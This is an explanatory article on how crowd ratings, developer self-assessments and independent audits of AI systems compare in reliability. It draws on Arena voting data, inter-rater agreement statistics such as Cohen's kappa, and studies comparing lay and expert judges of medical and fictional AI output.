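# Crowd Evaluation of AI Systems and Its Reliability Compared with Expert and Independent Audits

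## Crowd ratings, self-assessments and independent audits

In crowd evaluation, many members of the public, volunteers or paid, judge an AI system. Most are not specialists. They may rate the system's answers, choose the better of two answers, or report faults they come across. In a self-assessment, a developer tests its own system and reports the results. In an independent audit, a body outside the developer assesses the system against stated criteria, and is free to choose its methods and report its findings.

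Four questions separate the three: who chooses the test, who has access to the system, who pays, and who may publish.

| | Crowd evaluation | Self-assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the test | The organiser sets the question; on open sites the raters write their own prompts | The developer | The auditor, against stated criteria |
| Access to the system | Usually what any user sees | Everything, including usage logs and unreleased versions | Anything from the public version alone to internal documents and staff |
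| Who pays | The organiser, whose money may come from investors or developers | The developer | The developer under contract, or a government, university, charity or newsroom |
| Who may publish | The organiser | The developer, in full, in part or not at all | The auditor |

People use the word "audit" for quite different arrangements. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of audit work in universities, journalism, government and consulting, uses it for any assessment of a specific system against stated expectations, made for accountability by people who work separately from the engineers. A separate team inside the same company can qualify. The paper calls an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the company it examines and "external" if it has none. By this definition, the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires large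 platforms to hire are internal. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "independently audited" without knowing the terms of the auditor's contract.

### What each kind can observe

Suppose a user tells a health advice chatbot that she takes blood pressure tablets and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her back pain. The chatbot replies, clearly and kindly, that it is. This is bad advice for many people on such tablets, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some common blood pressure drugs, can harm the kidneys.

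Crowd raters will notice that the answer is clear, polite and to the point, but most will miss the absent warning because they would have to know the pharmacology already. A crowd does supply the question as people really ask it, without the name of the tablet, the dose or the kidney trouble of two years ago. Such questions are hard to get otherwise, since someone writing test questions may well include all of those details. When the chatbot does give a warning, a crowd can also say whether the people who need it can understand it.

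The developer can examine the system in much more depth. It can search its logs to find out how often users ask about combinations of drugs, run thousands of variants of the question before release, have doctors grade the replies, and compare the new version with the last one. If the warning disappears after an update, the developer's engineers are in the best position to find out why. The developer also picks the questions, sets the pass mark and decides whether to disclose failures.

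An independent auditor might ask pharmacists for a list of dangerous drug combinations, decide in advance what share of wrong answers is unacceptable, run the test and publish the result whatever it is. Without the logs, the auditor can't tell how often users ask such questions, so can't estimate how many received bad advice. If the developer replaces the model a week later, the findings apply to a model that is no longer in use.

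In all three cases, no one knows what the woman did after she closed the chat unless someone follows up with her. That requires a study of patients, which is different and slower work.

### Degrees of independence

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, Bogen (2025) sorts assessments into low, medium and high independence. The level depends on how much the developer controls which systems the assessor reviews, what questions the assessor may ask and what the assessor may disclose. It also depends on whether the assessor hopes for a long relationship with that developer or similar ones.

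Evaluations done inside the company have low independence, though the degree varies. Many firms have a risk or compliance team that oversees the product team, and an internal audit team that checks both. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date and an internal auditor whose job is to avoid lawsuits have different incentives to look hard for problems. Bogen also places some work by outsiders at this level. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had run evaluations in partnership with AI companies and said that nobody should treat them as meaningful oversight. At this level, a company can choose in advance the methods most likely to make its system look good, or report the good results and understate the rest. Bogen cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that found companies often fail to act on bad results from their own evaluations.

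Outside assessors working under contract fall between self-assessment and fully independent audit. Two audits of hiring software show how much the contract terms matter. HireVue, which sells video-interview assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much influence the company had over the wording of the findings. Pymetrics, another hiring company, worked with academic researchers, who published the contract, the audit protocol, the data-sharing agreement and the budget. Their university received the money as a research grant before they delivered any results. The company could remove proprietary information from the report, but the contract did not let it treat the findings as proprietary. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement for apparent conflicts of interest.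 Both audits tested claims about bias in a single product, but readers have much better grounds for trusting the pymetrics audit.

A government assessor does not guarantee a higher rating. The US AI Safety Institute agreed in 2024 to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but Bogen rates the arrangement as medium because the parties kept the details confidential.

The most independent auditors are journalists, academics, research institutes and advocacy groups that choose their own targets, bring their own funding and often work without the developer's knowledge. They have the fewest constraints on what they ask and publish, but they also tend to have the least access to the system. Usually they can test only the public version, after release, when the harm may already have happened. A system can also pass a statistical test for bias on its outputs while relying on stereotypes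 that only an inspection of its internals would reveal. Birhane and colleagues add that these auditors are vulnerable to retaliation from the company and to attacks on their methods.

So auditors usually have to give up either independence or access. Legal compulsion can secure both. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta had to accept an outside reviewer of its compliance reports. Meta could propose a candidate, but the government could object and ask a court to choose someone else, and the agreement listed the information that Meta had to hand over. Few assessments of AI systems are backed by a court, and for the health chatbot the realistic choice is often between a contracted auditor who can read the logs and an unpaid one who cannot.

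That trade-off is much of the reason to use both kinds of evaluation. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reviewed public comments on AI accountability and supported both. Developers already have the material needed to evaluate themselves, and measuring their own practice against an established protocol tends to improve how they manage risk, provided the results reach managers who care about them. The agency also judged internal evaluation to be the more mature practice, but that judgement deserves somewhat less weight because the comments cited for it come mostly from industry associations, whose members would face the outside audits.

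On the other side, NTIA argued that people who evaluate their own work may be more forgiving than outsiders, that independent checks on management have proved necessary in other fields, and that the public will not keep trusting results without them. It also said that companies often keep internal evaluations private, and that pressure to publish them may make them worse. BSA, the software industry's trade group, warned that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. BSA has an interest in saying so, but the worry is plausible. If it is right, companies assess themselves more candidly in private, but the public can't use those private assessments as evidence and needs another source.

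### How Arena works and how it grew

The largest public source of crowd evidence is Arena, a website where anyone can compare AI models. A user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better answer, which is called a pairwise vote. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings, so votes between two models that the user picked by name are excluded. The site computes each model's rating from its wins and losses using the Bradley-Terry statistical model.

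The answers to the four questions are mixed for Arena. Users write the prompts, so no developer controls the test. But developers choose which unreleased models to submit under codenames, and such a model's score joins the public ranking only if the model meets both the developer's own criteria for release and Arena's policy. Arena shares conversations with model developers and in public research datasets after removing identifying details. It earns its income by selling evaluations to businesses, including the models' developers.

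Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created the site, first as Chatbot Arena and later as LMArena. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) recounts that it began as a research project in 2023. Its founders formed a company in 2025. The site collected a little over 3 million votes in its first two years, but LMArena reported 50 million between May 2025 and January 2026, when it shortened its name to Arena. By June 2026 Arena claimed more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or about one vote for every eight or nine conversations.

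The text ranking, which people quote most, is based on fewer votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models there, using 9,241,799 votes. Votes for the site's other rankings, which cover images, video, web development and more, probably account for much of the difference. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with a rating of 1,527, seven points ahead of the next model.

### Reliability and validity

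The nine million votes in the text ranking are strong evidence in one respect, reliability, which is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. Each vote involves two models, so the ranking has about 43,000 votes per model on average. If those votes were a random sample, the margin of error for a model's share of wins would be only about half a percentage point either way, compared with about ten points for 100 votes. Even when individual voters are erratic, the average will be stable if there are enough voters and their errors are independent.

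Validity is how far a measurement captures what its users say it measures, so it depends on the claim being made, and more votes do not improve it. Suppose two health chatbots compete on a voting site and the friendlier one wins 60% of the votes, this month and again next month. The result is a reliable and reasonably valid measure of which chatbot the site's users prefer. It is just as reliable as a measure of which one gives safer advice, but its validity is doubtful, because most voters could not have spotted a missing warning about ibuprofen.

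The distinction also applies to self-assessments and independent audits. A developer may put the same 500 multiple-choice medical questions to its chatbot every week and get nearly the same score each time, without learning how the chatbot handles people who leave out half their symptoms. An auditor may ask the right questions, but two pharmacists may still disagree about which answers are acceptable.

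### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest check on a pair of raters is their agreement rate, the share of items on which they give the same verdict. This rate can be badly misleading, because two raters who approve most items will often agree by chance. Suppose two raters mark the same 100 chatbot answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each approves 80 answers, and they agree on 80. If each had approved 80% of the answers at random, both would be expected to approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both to reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, for 68% agreement by chance.

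Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that could have been achieved above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.38 is modest. The raters both approve 70 answers, both reject 10, and split on the other 20. The second rater rejects only half of the 20 answers that the first rejects. If the raters are meant to catch bad medical advice, this low agreement on rejections matters far more than their 80% agreement overall.

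Raw agreement between raters becomes more misleading as faults become rarer. If two raters each approve 95 of 100 answers but reject none of the same ones, they still agree on 90. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is slightly below zero. The correction is smaller when verdicts divide evenly. In pairwise votes without ties, where each answer is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, chance agreement on which side wins is about 50%, so an 80% agreement rate gives a kappa of 0.6.

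Because kappa depends on how common each verdict is, it is also hard to compare across studies. A kappa of 0.4 in two studies does not mean the raters are equally good if one set of answers has many faults and the other has few. A careful evaluator publishes the four counts (both approve, both reject, and the two kinds of split) along with kappa, so readers can see where the raters disagree.

A high kappa between two members of the public shows that they apply similar standards, but those standards may be wrong. For some evidence of validity, an evaluator can compute kappa between the crowd's verdict and an expert label, which is a specialist's verdict on the same item. The specialist may also be wrong. A crowd that agrees imperfectly with one pharmacist may agree as well as a second pharmacist would, and the evaluator can find out only by having a second pharmacist grade the same answers.

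## Which questions a crowd can answer as well as experts

Researchers have tested whether a crowd can stand in for experts by having both judge the same answers in general chat, medical advice and fiction, mostly with models that are now several generations old. How closely the crowd matched the experts depended largely on whether an ordinary reader could have spotted the mistakes. It also depended on how much the experts agreed with each other, since a crowd can hardly match experts who disagree.

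### Everyday chatbot questions

The best-known comparison comes from the founders of Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample of 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, all released in 2023. Two experts, both graduate students at Berkeley, then judged the same pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. They were instructed to check the facts with a search engine, and they spent three to five minutes on each pair.

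The crowd agreed with an expert on 73% to 83% of the pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. The table also includes a rough estimate of how often two raters would have agreed by chance, given how often each preferred GPT-4-Turbo.

| Raters | Agreement, against Llama-2-13B | By chance | Agreement, against GPT-3.5-Turbo | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
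| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues consider this good agreement. They attribute most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

Correcting for chance agreement makes the result look much weaker. The crowd chose GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, and the two experts chose it 89% and 87% of the time. Votes this lopsided would often agree by chance, so the crowd's kappa is only about −0.07 with one expert and 0.18 with the other, while the experts' kappa with each other is 0.51. When GPT-4-Turbo is compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the crowd's kappas with the experts are higher, at 0.20 and 0.42, and the experts' kappa with each other is only 0.16. These kappas are rough, because the sample is small and the calculation assumes that every vote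 picked a winner.

The crowd and the experts picked the same overall winner in both match-ups, by fairly similar margins. This is a good reason to trust a crowd to say which of two very unequal models is better, but a much weaker reason to trust its judgment of individual answers, which evaluators need in order to find the bad ones. A crowd and a panel of experts also may not agree on the order of two models as close as the top two in Arena's text ranking.

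The comparison also does not separate expertise from effort. The experts were not specialists in the subject of each prompt. They had a search engine, several minutes and an instruction to check the answers, and a paid crowd given the same might close part of the gap. The voters also had an advantage, since they had written the prompts and knew what they wanted the answers for. If a voter prefers the shorter of two sound travel plans and an expert prefers the longer one, it is hard to call the voter wrong. Most disagreements between the two experts were also differences in preference, on prompts with no correct answer.

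Arena's data cannot show how often its voters agree with each other, because each conversation has only one voter. An earlier paper by much the same team, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), measured agreement among 58 raters, mostly graduate students. They cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models, the strongest of them GPT-4, to 80 two-part questions that the team had written on subjects from writing to mathematics. On the first part of each question, two raters who both picked a winner picked the same one 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (a kappa of about 0.62). When ties counted as a third possible verdict, raters agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% by chance (a kappa of about 0.45). No crowd voted on these questions, but the results give a realistic ceiling for one, since a crowd that agreed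 with one of these raters 80% of the time would be doing as well as another graduate student.

### Medical answers that most readers cannot check

In medicine, a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that people had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

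In one of the questions, a patient asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The HealthTap doctor says no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's reply is that surgery may help but nobody can guarantee it. A reader who does not already know what causes the condition has no way to choose between the two answers, and GPT-3's sounds suitably careful.

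In the second experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing the source. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They said they would follow the advice about equally often for all three. Lay readers may have noticed some difference in accuracy, but they were nearly useless at screening out bad advice, since they rejected only 13% of the answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy.

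The same readers found the AI answers easier to understand, rating them about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' replies. These ratings are good evidence of how clear the answers are to readers, which a clinic that uses a chatbot would want to know.

The physicians' grades also need scrutiny. Three grades of "maybe" and one "yes" were enough to put an answer in the low-accuracy group, so the answers in that group were not necessarily wrong. The graders also seem to have known that they were grading AI. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated the AI answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know the source found no significant difference. Differences between the two groups of physicians could explain this result, but the most likely explanation is that knowing the answers came from AI lowered the grades.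 Some of the low-accuracy answers that the public accepted may therefore have been acceptable.

The experiment tested whether readers notice errors, so its finding still largely applies even though GPT-3 is long out of date. Current models make fewer errors of this sort, but those that remain in their well-written answers are unlikely to be easier to notice.

### Fiction, where readers want different things

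Trained and untrained readers can reach opposite verdicts on fiction, even though it has no equivalent of the missing drug warning. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI excerpts of up to 450 words, written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The human writers held or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree for creative writers in the United States. The AI excerpts came from the 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were 516 college-educated general readers and 28 MFA-trained readers, who were drawn from the writers but never judged their own work. They made 10,920 blind choices about which excerpt was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

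When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing for quality, choosing the AI text in roughly 27% of pairs. General readers chose the AI text in roughly 57%. The corresponding odds ratios were 0.13 and 1.82. This ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, so a value below 1 favours the human, and differences look larger than they do as percentages. On style, the trained readers again favoured the human writing, while the general readers showed no significant preference.

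The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on one author's complete works at a time. Both groups now preferred the AI's writing. Trained readers chose it 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. Before fine-tuning, trained readers had penalised text that software could recognise as machine-written, partly for its clichés, while general readers had minded much less. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing, which sharply narrowed the gap between crowd and experts. A finding about whether the crowd agrees with experts on fiction may therefore not hold for the next model.

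The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 on the quality of the prompted AI texts, against 0.08 among general readers. Agreement that low would be a serious problem in a test of drug knowledge, but here it may only mean that people like different books. With hundreds of readers, the 57% is still a usable estimate of what this audience prefers. A publisher forecasting sales should give it more weight than the verdict of 28 writers, though the writers are the better guide for a publisher who wants someone to imitate a particular novelist.

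*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a 2026 paper on a similar experiment, reports the same reversal and includes interviews with the writers afterwards. After learning that they had preferred AI text, many of them placed the value of writing in the intention and process behind it rather than in the quality of the page. That is a respectable view of literature, but evaluators should settle the criterion before anyone sees the results, whether the judges are experts or members of the public.

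### How often experts agree with each other

The largest body of evidence on expert agreement about AI answers comes from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI published in 2025. Physicians read a conversation and decide whether the chatbot's reply meets a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

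The agreement rate was about 78%, but because 77% of all verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers reported that physicians agreed with each other only 55% to 75% of the time, perhaps because the developers weighted the verdicts differently.

Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few harsh or careless doctors would not resolve the disagreement. No medical specialty differed clearly from another. Grading within one's own specialty made no detectable difference, but the researchers had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded, so that test could easily have missed an effect.

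About 82% of the variation came from how particular doctors reacted to particular cases, not from overall differences between doctors or between criteria. Doctors disagreed on 1.9% of cases when nearly everyone had passed the answer, and on 38.5% when fewer than half had. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a near-unanimous pass leaves little room for disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted for most of this effect and still found that doctors agree on clearly good or bad answers and disagree on borderline ones, which are often the cases experts are hired to judge.

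One cause of disagreement is fixable. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for a question with no uncertainty. Medical uncertainty, where the evidence itself is unsettled, made no difference. Evaluators could therefore improve agreement somewhat by filling in the missing facts, although missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation. But real patients do leave out details such as the name of a tablet, and a question with those details added no longer tests how the chatbot copes without them. It may be wiser to leave the question incomplete and tell the graders what a good reply must do about the gap, such as asking which tablet the patient takes.

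Experts also disagree in fields other than AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall and 48% on one borderline category. They also cite field trials in which psychiatrists diagnosing major depression had a kappa of 0.28.

Research proposals may be harder still to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals that a model had written. At first, the researchers' preferences between proposals matched an estimated 53% of the time, little better than chance. The four researchers who had scored each group of proposals then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals scored at least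 two points apart on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement was 77% on these pairs, and 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

The 77% agreement rate is accurate for those 92 pairs, but it is a poor guide to how often two researchers would agree about unfiltered proposals, because each filter removed hard cases. The discussions are more encouraging, because they showed that some disagreements came from one person misreading the proposal. Agreement was measured between people from different discussion pairs, so the improvement cannot simply come from one colleague persuading another. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from discussion and how much from dropping the unsure verdicts.

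When an expert rater in the MT-Bench experiment disagreed with GPT-4's choice, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters were willing to change their choice in 34% of those cases. They may have been correcting a mistake or giving way to a fluent argument, but either way, labels that change this easily are a weak standard for judging a crowd.

Experts are worth paying for when the work is long and its faults take skill to find. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tried six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, a difference that did not show in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two roughly tie.

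It is unclear how stable that difference is. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous versions of the same two model families led that round, both with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). With so few tasks, one or two unusual results can move an average by several points. The grades also reflect what Epoch wants from its staff, and another employer might want something different.

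### Why a larger crowd does not remove shared mistakes

Crowds have one advantage over any small panel of experts, which is their size. Suppose that each voter picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), which makes 64.8%. For any odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the general formula is

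P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The French mathematician Condorcet published the idea in 1785, and it works in both directions.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
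| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Random errors, such as misclicks or lapses in attention, cancel out because they fall on both sides. Shared errors remain, so if a fluent wrong answer misleads slightly more than half of the voters, each extra voter makes that answer more likely to win. For the questions in the right-hand column, an evaluator would do better asking one person than a thousand.

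Real question sets mix questions that most voters get right with questions that most get wrong. In a set of 100 items, for example, each voter might have a 70% chance of being right on 80 items and, because of a persuasive mistake, only a 45% chance on the other 20. The average voter would get 65 items right. A majority vote of 101 people would get about 83 right, but a vote of 1,001 would get only 80, because the larger crowd would get nearly all of the 20 deceptive items wrong. The extra 900 voters would make the result look more precise even though it was slightly less accurate.

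The medical experiment suggests that 45% can be too high. If every answer in the low-accuracy group was invalid, lay readers judged 13% of them correctly, and a majority of 11 such readers would reject a typical invalid answer about once in 800 tries. These figures are too low because "low accuracy" was loosely defined, but a bigger crowd would still not have helped.

All of these calculations assume that, for items of the same difficulty, voters err independently of one another. Often they don't, because voters may share a background, a source of misinformation, or a weakness for length, formatting and flattery. Even a weak correlation between their errors removes most of the benefit of a large crowd. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.1, the vote share from 101 people is only as steady as the share from about nine independent people (101 ÷ (1 + 100 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2). At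 that correlation, no crowd of any size gives a steadier vote share than ten independent people would.

Adding experts, like adding crowd raters, reduces independent errors but not shared biases. A third or fourth physician will help with a borderline case if each judges it independently. If all of them mark an answer down because it is labeled "AI", a panel of twenty will show that bias more consistently than a panel of two, and the remedy is to remove the label.

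### How to sort the questions

Before collecting votes, an evaluator can ask whether each question has a factual answer or is a matter of preference, whether raters can check a factual answer with the time and tools provided, and whether the answer affects the raters themselves.

When a question is purely a matter of preference, there is no correct answer to check, and the people who will live with the result have the best claim to decide. Having a stake in a factual question gives raters a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to judge the answer. For example, a woman who asks an AI system about her blood pressure tablets has more at stake than any pharmacist, but she lacks the knowledge to notice that the reply omits a warning. However, only she knows whether she could follow the reply's advice.

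| Question about a health chatbot | Fact or preference | Can a lay rater check it? | Who bears the effects? | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tone do you prefer? | Preference | Nothing to check | Patients | A crowd of likely users |
| Could you follow the advice at home? | Fact about the rater | Yes | Patients | A crowd of likely users |
| Does the cited page contain the quoted sentence? | Fact | Yes, with a minute and a browser | Patients | A crowd told to look it up |
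| Is ibuprofen safe with this tablet? | Fact | No | Patients | At least two pharmacists |
| How readily should it send people to hospital? | Both | Only in part | Patients and hospitals | Doctors on the risks; patients and hospital staff on the trade-off |

The questions in the third row require effort more than expertise, as the graduate students with their search engine suggest, but they are the ones evaluators most easily mistake for expert work. Many questions about computer code belong in this row too. Anyone can run a small program and check whether the button works, although almost no one but a programmer can see that it stores passwords unsafely.

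A vote on "which answer is better?" combines several rows of the table. The rater weighs tone, clarity and accuracy without reporting the weights, and no later analysis of the vote alone can separate the three. Asking the crowd one narrower question and the pharmacists another costs more but gives results that someone can act on.

For some questions, it will be unclear whether a crowd can judge the answers as well as experts, and none of the experiments above gives a separate figure for legal advice, scientific claims or professional code. A small trial is the best guide in these cases. Two specialists independently grade the same few hundred answers, including enough bad ones to make the test meaningful, and a crowd grades them too. The evaluator then checks how many of the answers rejected by both specialists were also rejected by the crowd. If both specialists reject the same 40 answers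 and the crowd rejects 36 of them, the crowd can do the first round of screening. If it rejects only five, the evaluator should use the crowd for questions of clarity and pay the specialists for the rest.

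## Choosing the raters and the question put to them

An evaluator can open a website to volunteers, pay a panel whose members match some population, or hire people with a particular skill. These groups differ in cost, in what they ask the AI, and in the mistakes they make.

### Volunteers, paid panels and specialists

Volunteers cost very little per vote, but the evaluator has no control over who votes. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by the topic of the prompt. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and 205 asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models. This mix matters because models have different strengths. Three of Anthropic's eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing and analysis, but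 none made the overall top 20, so the overall ranking would have misled a firm that wanted a model for its spreadsheets.

People who enjoy testing models are also an unusual group. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users try out models, recruited 51 volunteers through social media. Only 6% were non-technical, and 92% used AI every day.

A paid panel costs more but lets the evaluator set quotas. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study of 28 models by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. Prolific recruited 23,404 people from the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant picked a topic, most often health (12.9% of conversations), sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once, and then compared the models on five questions. At £9 an hour and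 about 15 minutes a session, participants were paid roughly £2.25 per comparison, or about £54,000 for the whole study.

| | Volunteers | Paid panel | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very little per vote | About £2.25 per comparison in HUMAINE | Professional rates |
| Coverage | Whoever visits; on Arena, many programmers | Can match a population by age, politics and so on, but only among people who do paid online tasks | A few people with one kind of knowledge |
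| Typical error | Careless votes and unrepresentative prompts | Rushed or AI-written answers; missed factual errors | Disagreement on borderline cases; poor guide to what lay users understand |

### How far groups of raters differ

Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average gap was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among those aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

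Some of this movement is due to chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only about 130 to 190 per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart. But the political and ethnic groups were of similar size, so chance should affect them about as much. Age therefore probably matters more than either. Prolific sells access to panels like this one, so it has an interest in showing that representative samples matter, though it released the data for others to check.

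*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, with 174,000 votes on 33 models, and also reports substantial disagreement between groups of Arena voters. In the HUMAINE subset it analyzes, one ethnic group supplied 14,266 votes and another only 1,392, so a simple total would mostly reflect the larger group's preferences. Two earlier datasets, DICES (2023) and PRISM (2024), also recorded raters' backgrounds so that researchers could study how groups differ. HUMAINE covers two English-speaking countries, so an evaluator whose users speak Spanish or Hindi would need a separate panel.

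Weighting can correct for an unrepresentative mix of raters. Suppose 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer chatbot A. A site where 80% of voters are young will report 56% support for A (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40). If the chatbot's actual users are half young and half old, weighting the votes to match gives the correct figure of 50%. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to the American and British censuses for this reason. Weighting does not correct for self-selection within a group, because sixty-year-olds who test chatbots for fun may want quite different things from other sixty-year-olds.

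Whether to keep a disagreement or average it out depends on whether it is stable and whether the question is a matter of taste. To test stability, the evaluator can split each age group at random and rank the models separately in each half. If the two older halves agree and differ from both younger halves, the difference is probably real, and the evaluator should report it or even choose a different model for each audience. If two halves of the same group differ as much as old and young do, the differences are mostly noise and the evaluator should average them out.

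Averaging the groups' ratings does not settle a question of fact, such as whether the ibuprofen advice is safe, but a stable difference between the groups can show which people a bad reply would mislead.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

Choosing between two answers is easy, but the choice shows only which one the rater prefers. If two health chatbots both leave out a necessary warning, one of them still wins. Scoring each answer separately can reveal that both are bad, but raters may use the scale differently, and a lenient rater may give a 7 to an answer that a strict rater would give a 5. A yes-or-no question about whether an answer meets a written criterion, like those in HealthBench, leaves less room for such differences.

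Raters should not see the models' names, since physicians who knew that an answer came from AI seem to have graded it more harshly.

Raters also need to be able to call a tie. Jung and colleagues found that Arena's users picked a winner for 79% of the bare greetings, where the replies often barely differed in quality. Without a tie option, raters with no preference would cast even more of these votes. Arena also lets users mark both answers as bad, which is worth copying because developers need to respond differently to two good answers than to two dangerous ones.

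In HUMAINE, raters declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Few ordinary conversations test safety, so raters often had nothing to compare, and the ties don't show that the models were equally safe. To measure safety, an evaluator has to supply prompts that could produce an unsafe answer.

The ties also show that an overall preference reveals little about the reasons for it. Among raters aged 18 to 34, 32% of comparisons ended in a tie on task performance and reasoning, but fewer than 10% ended in a tie overall. So in at least 22% of comparisons, these raters chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in how well the models did the task. Rankings also varied by question. Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it conversed and twelfth for trust, ethics and safety.

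Even when an answer is either right or wrong, a general vote measures correctness imperfectly. Jung and colleagues had two AI models mark the answers to 2,143 mathematical prompts from Arena and kept only the cases where the models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one 74% of the time. Some of the other votes may have been ties, but users also made mistakes on problems they could have checked with a calculator, such as those involving discounts, taxes and square roots. When both answers were right, users still picked a winner 56% of the time, perhaps because one explanation was clearer.

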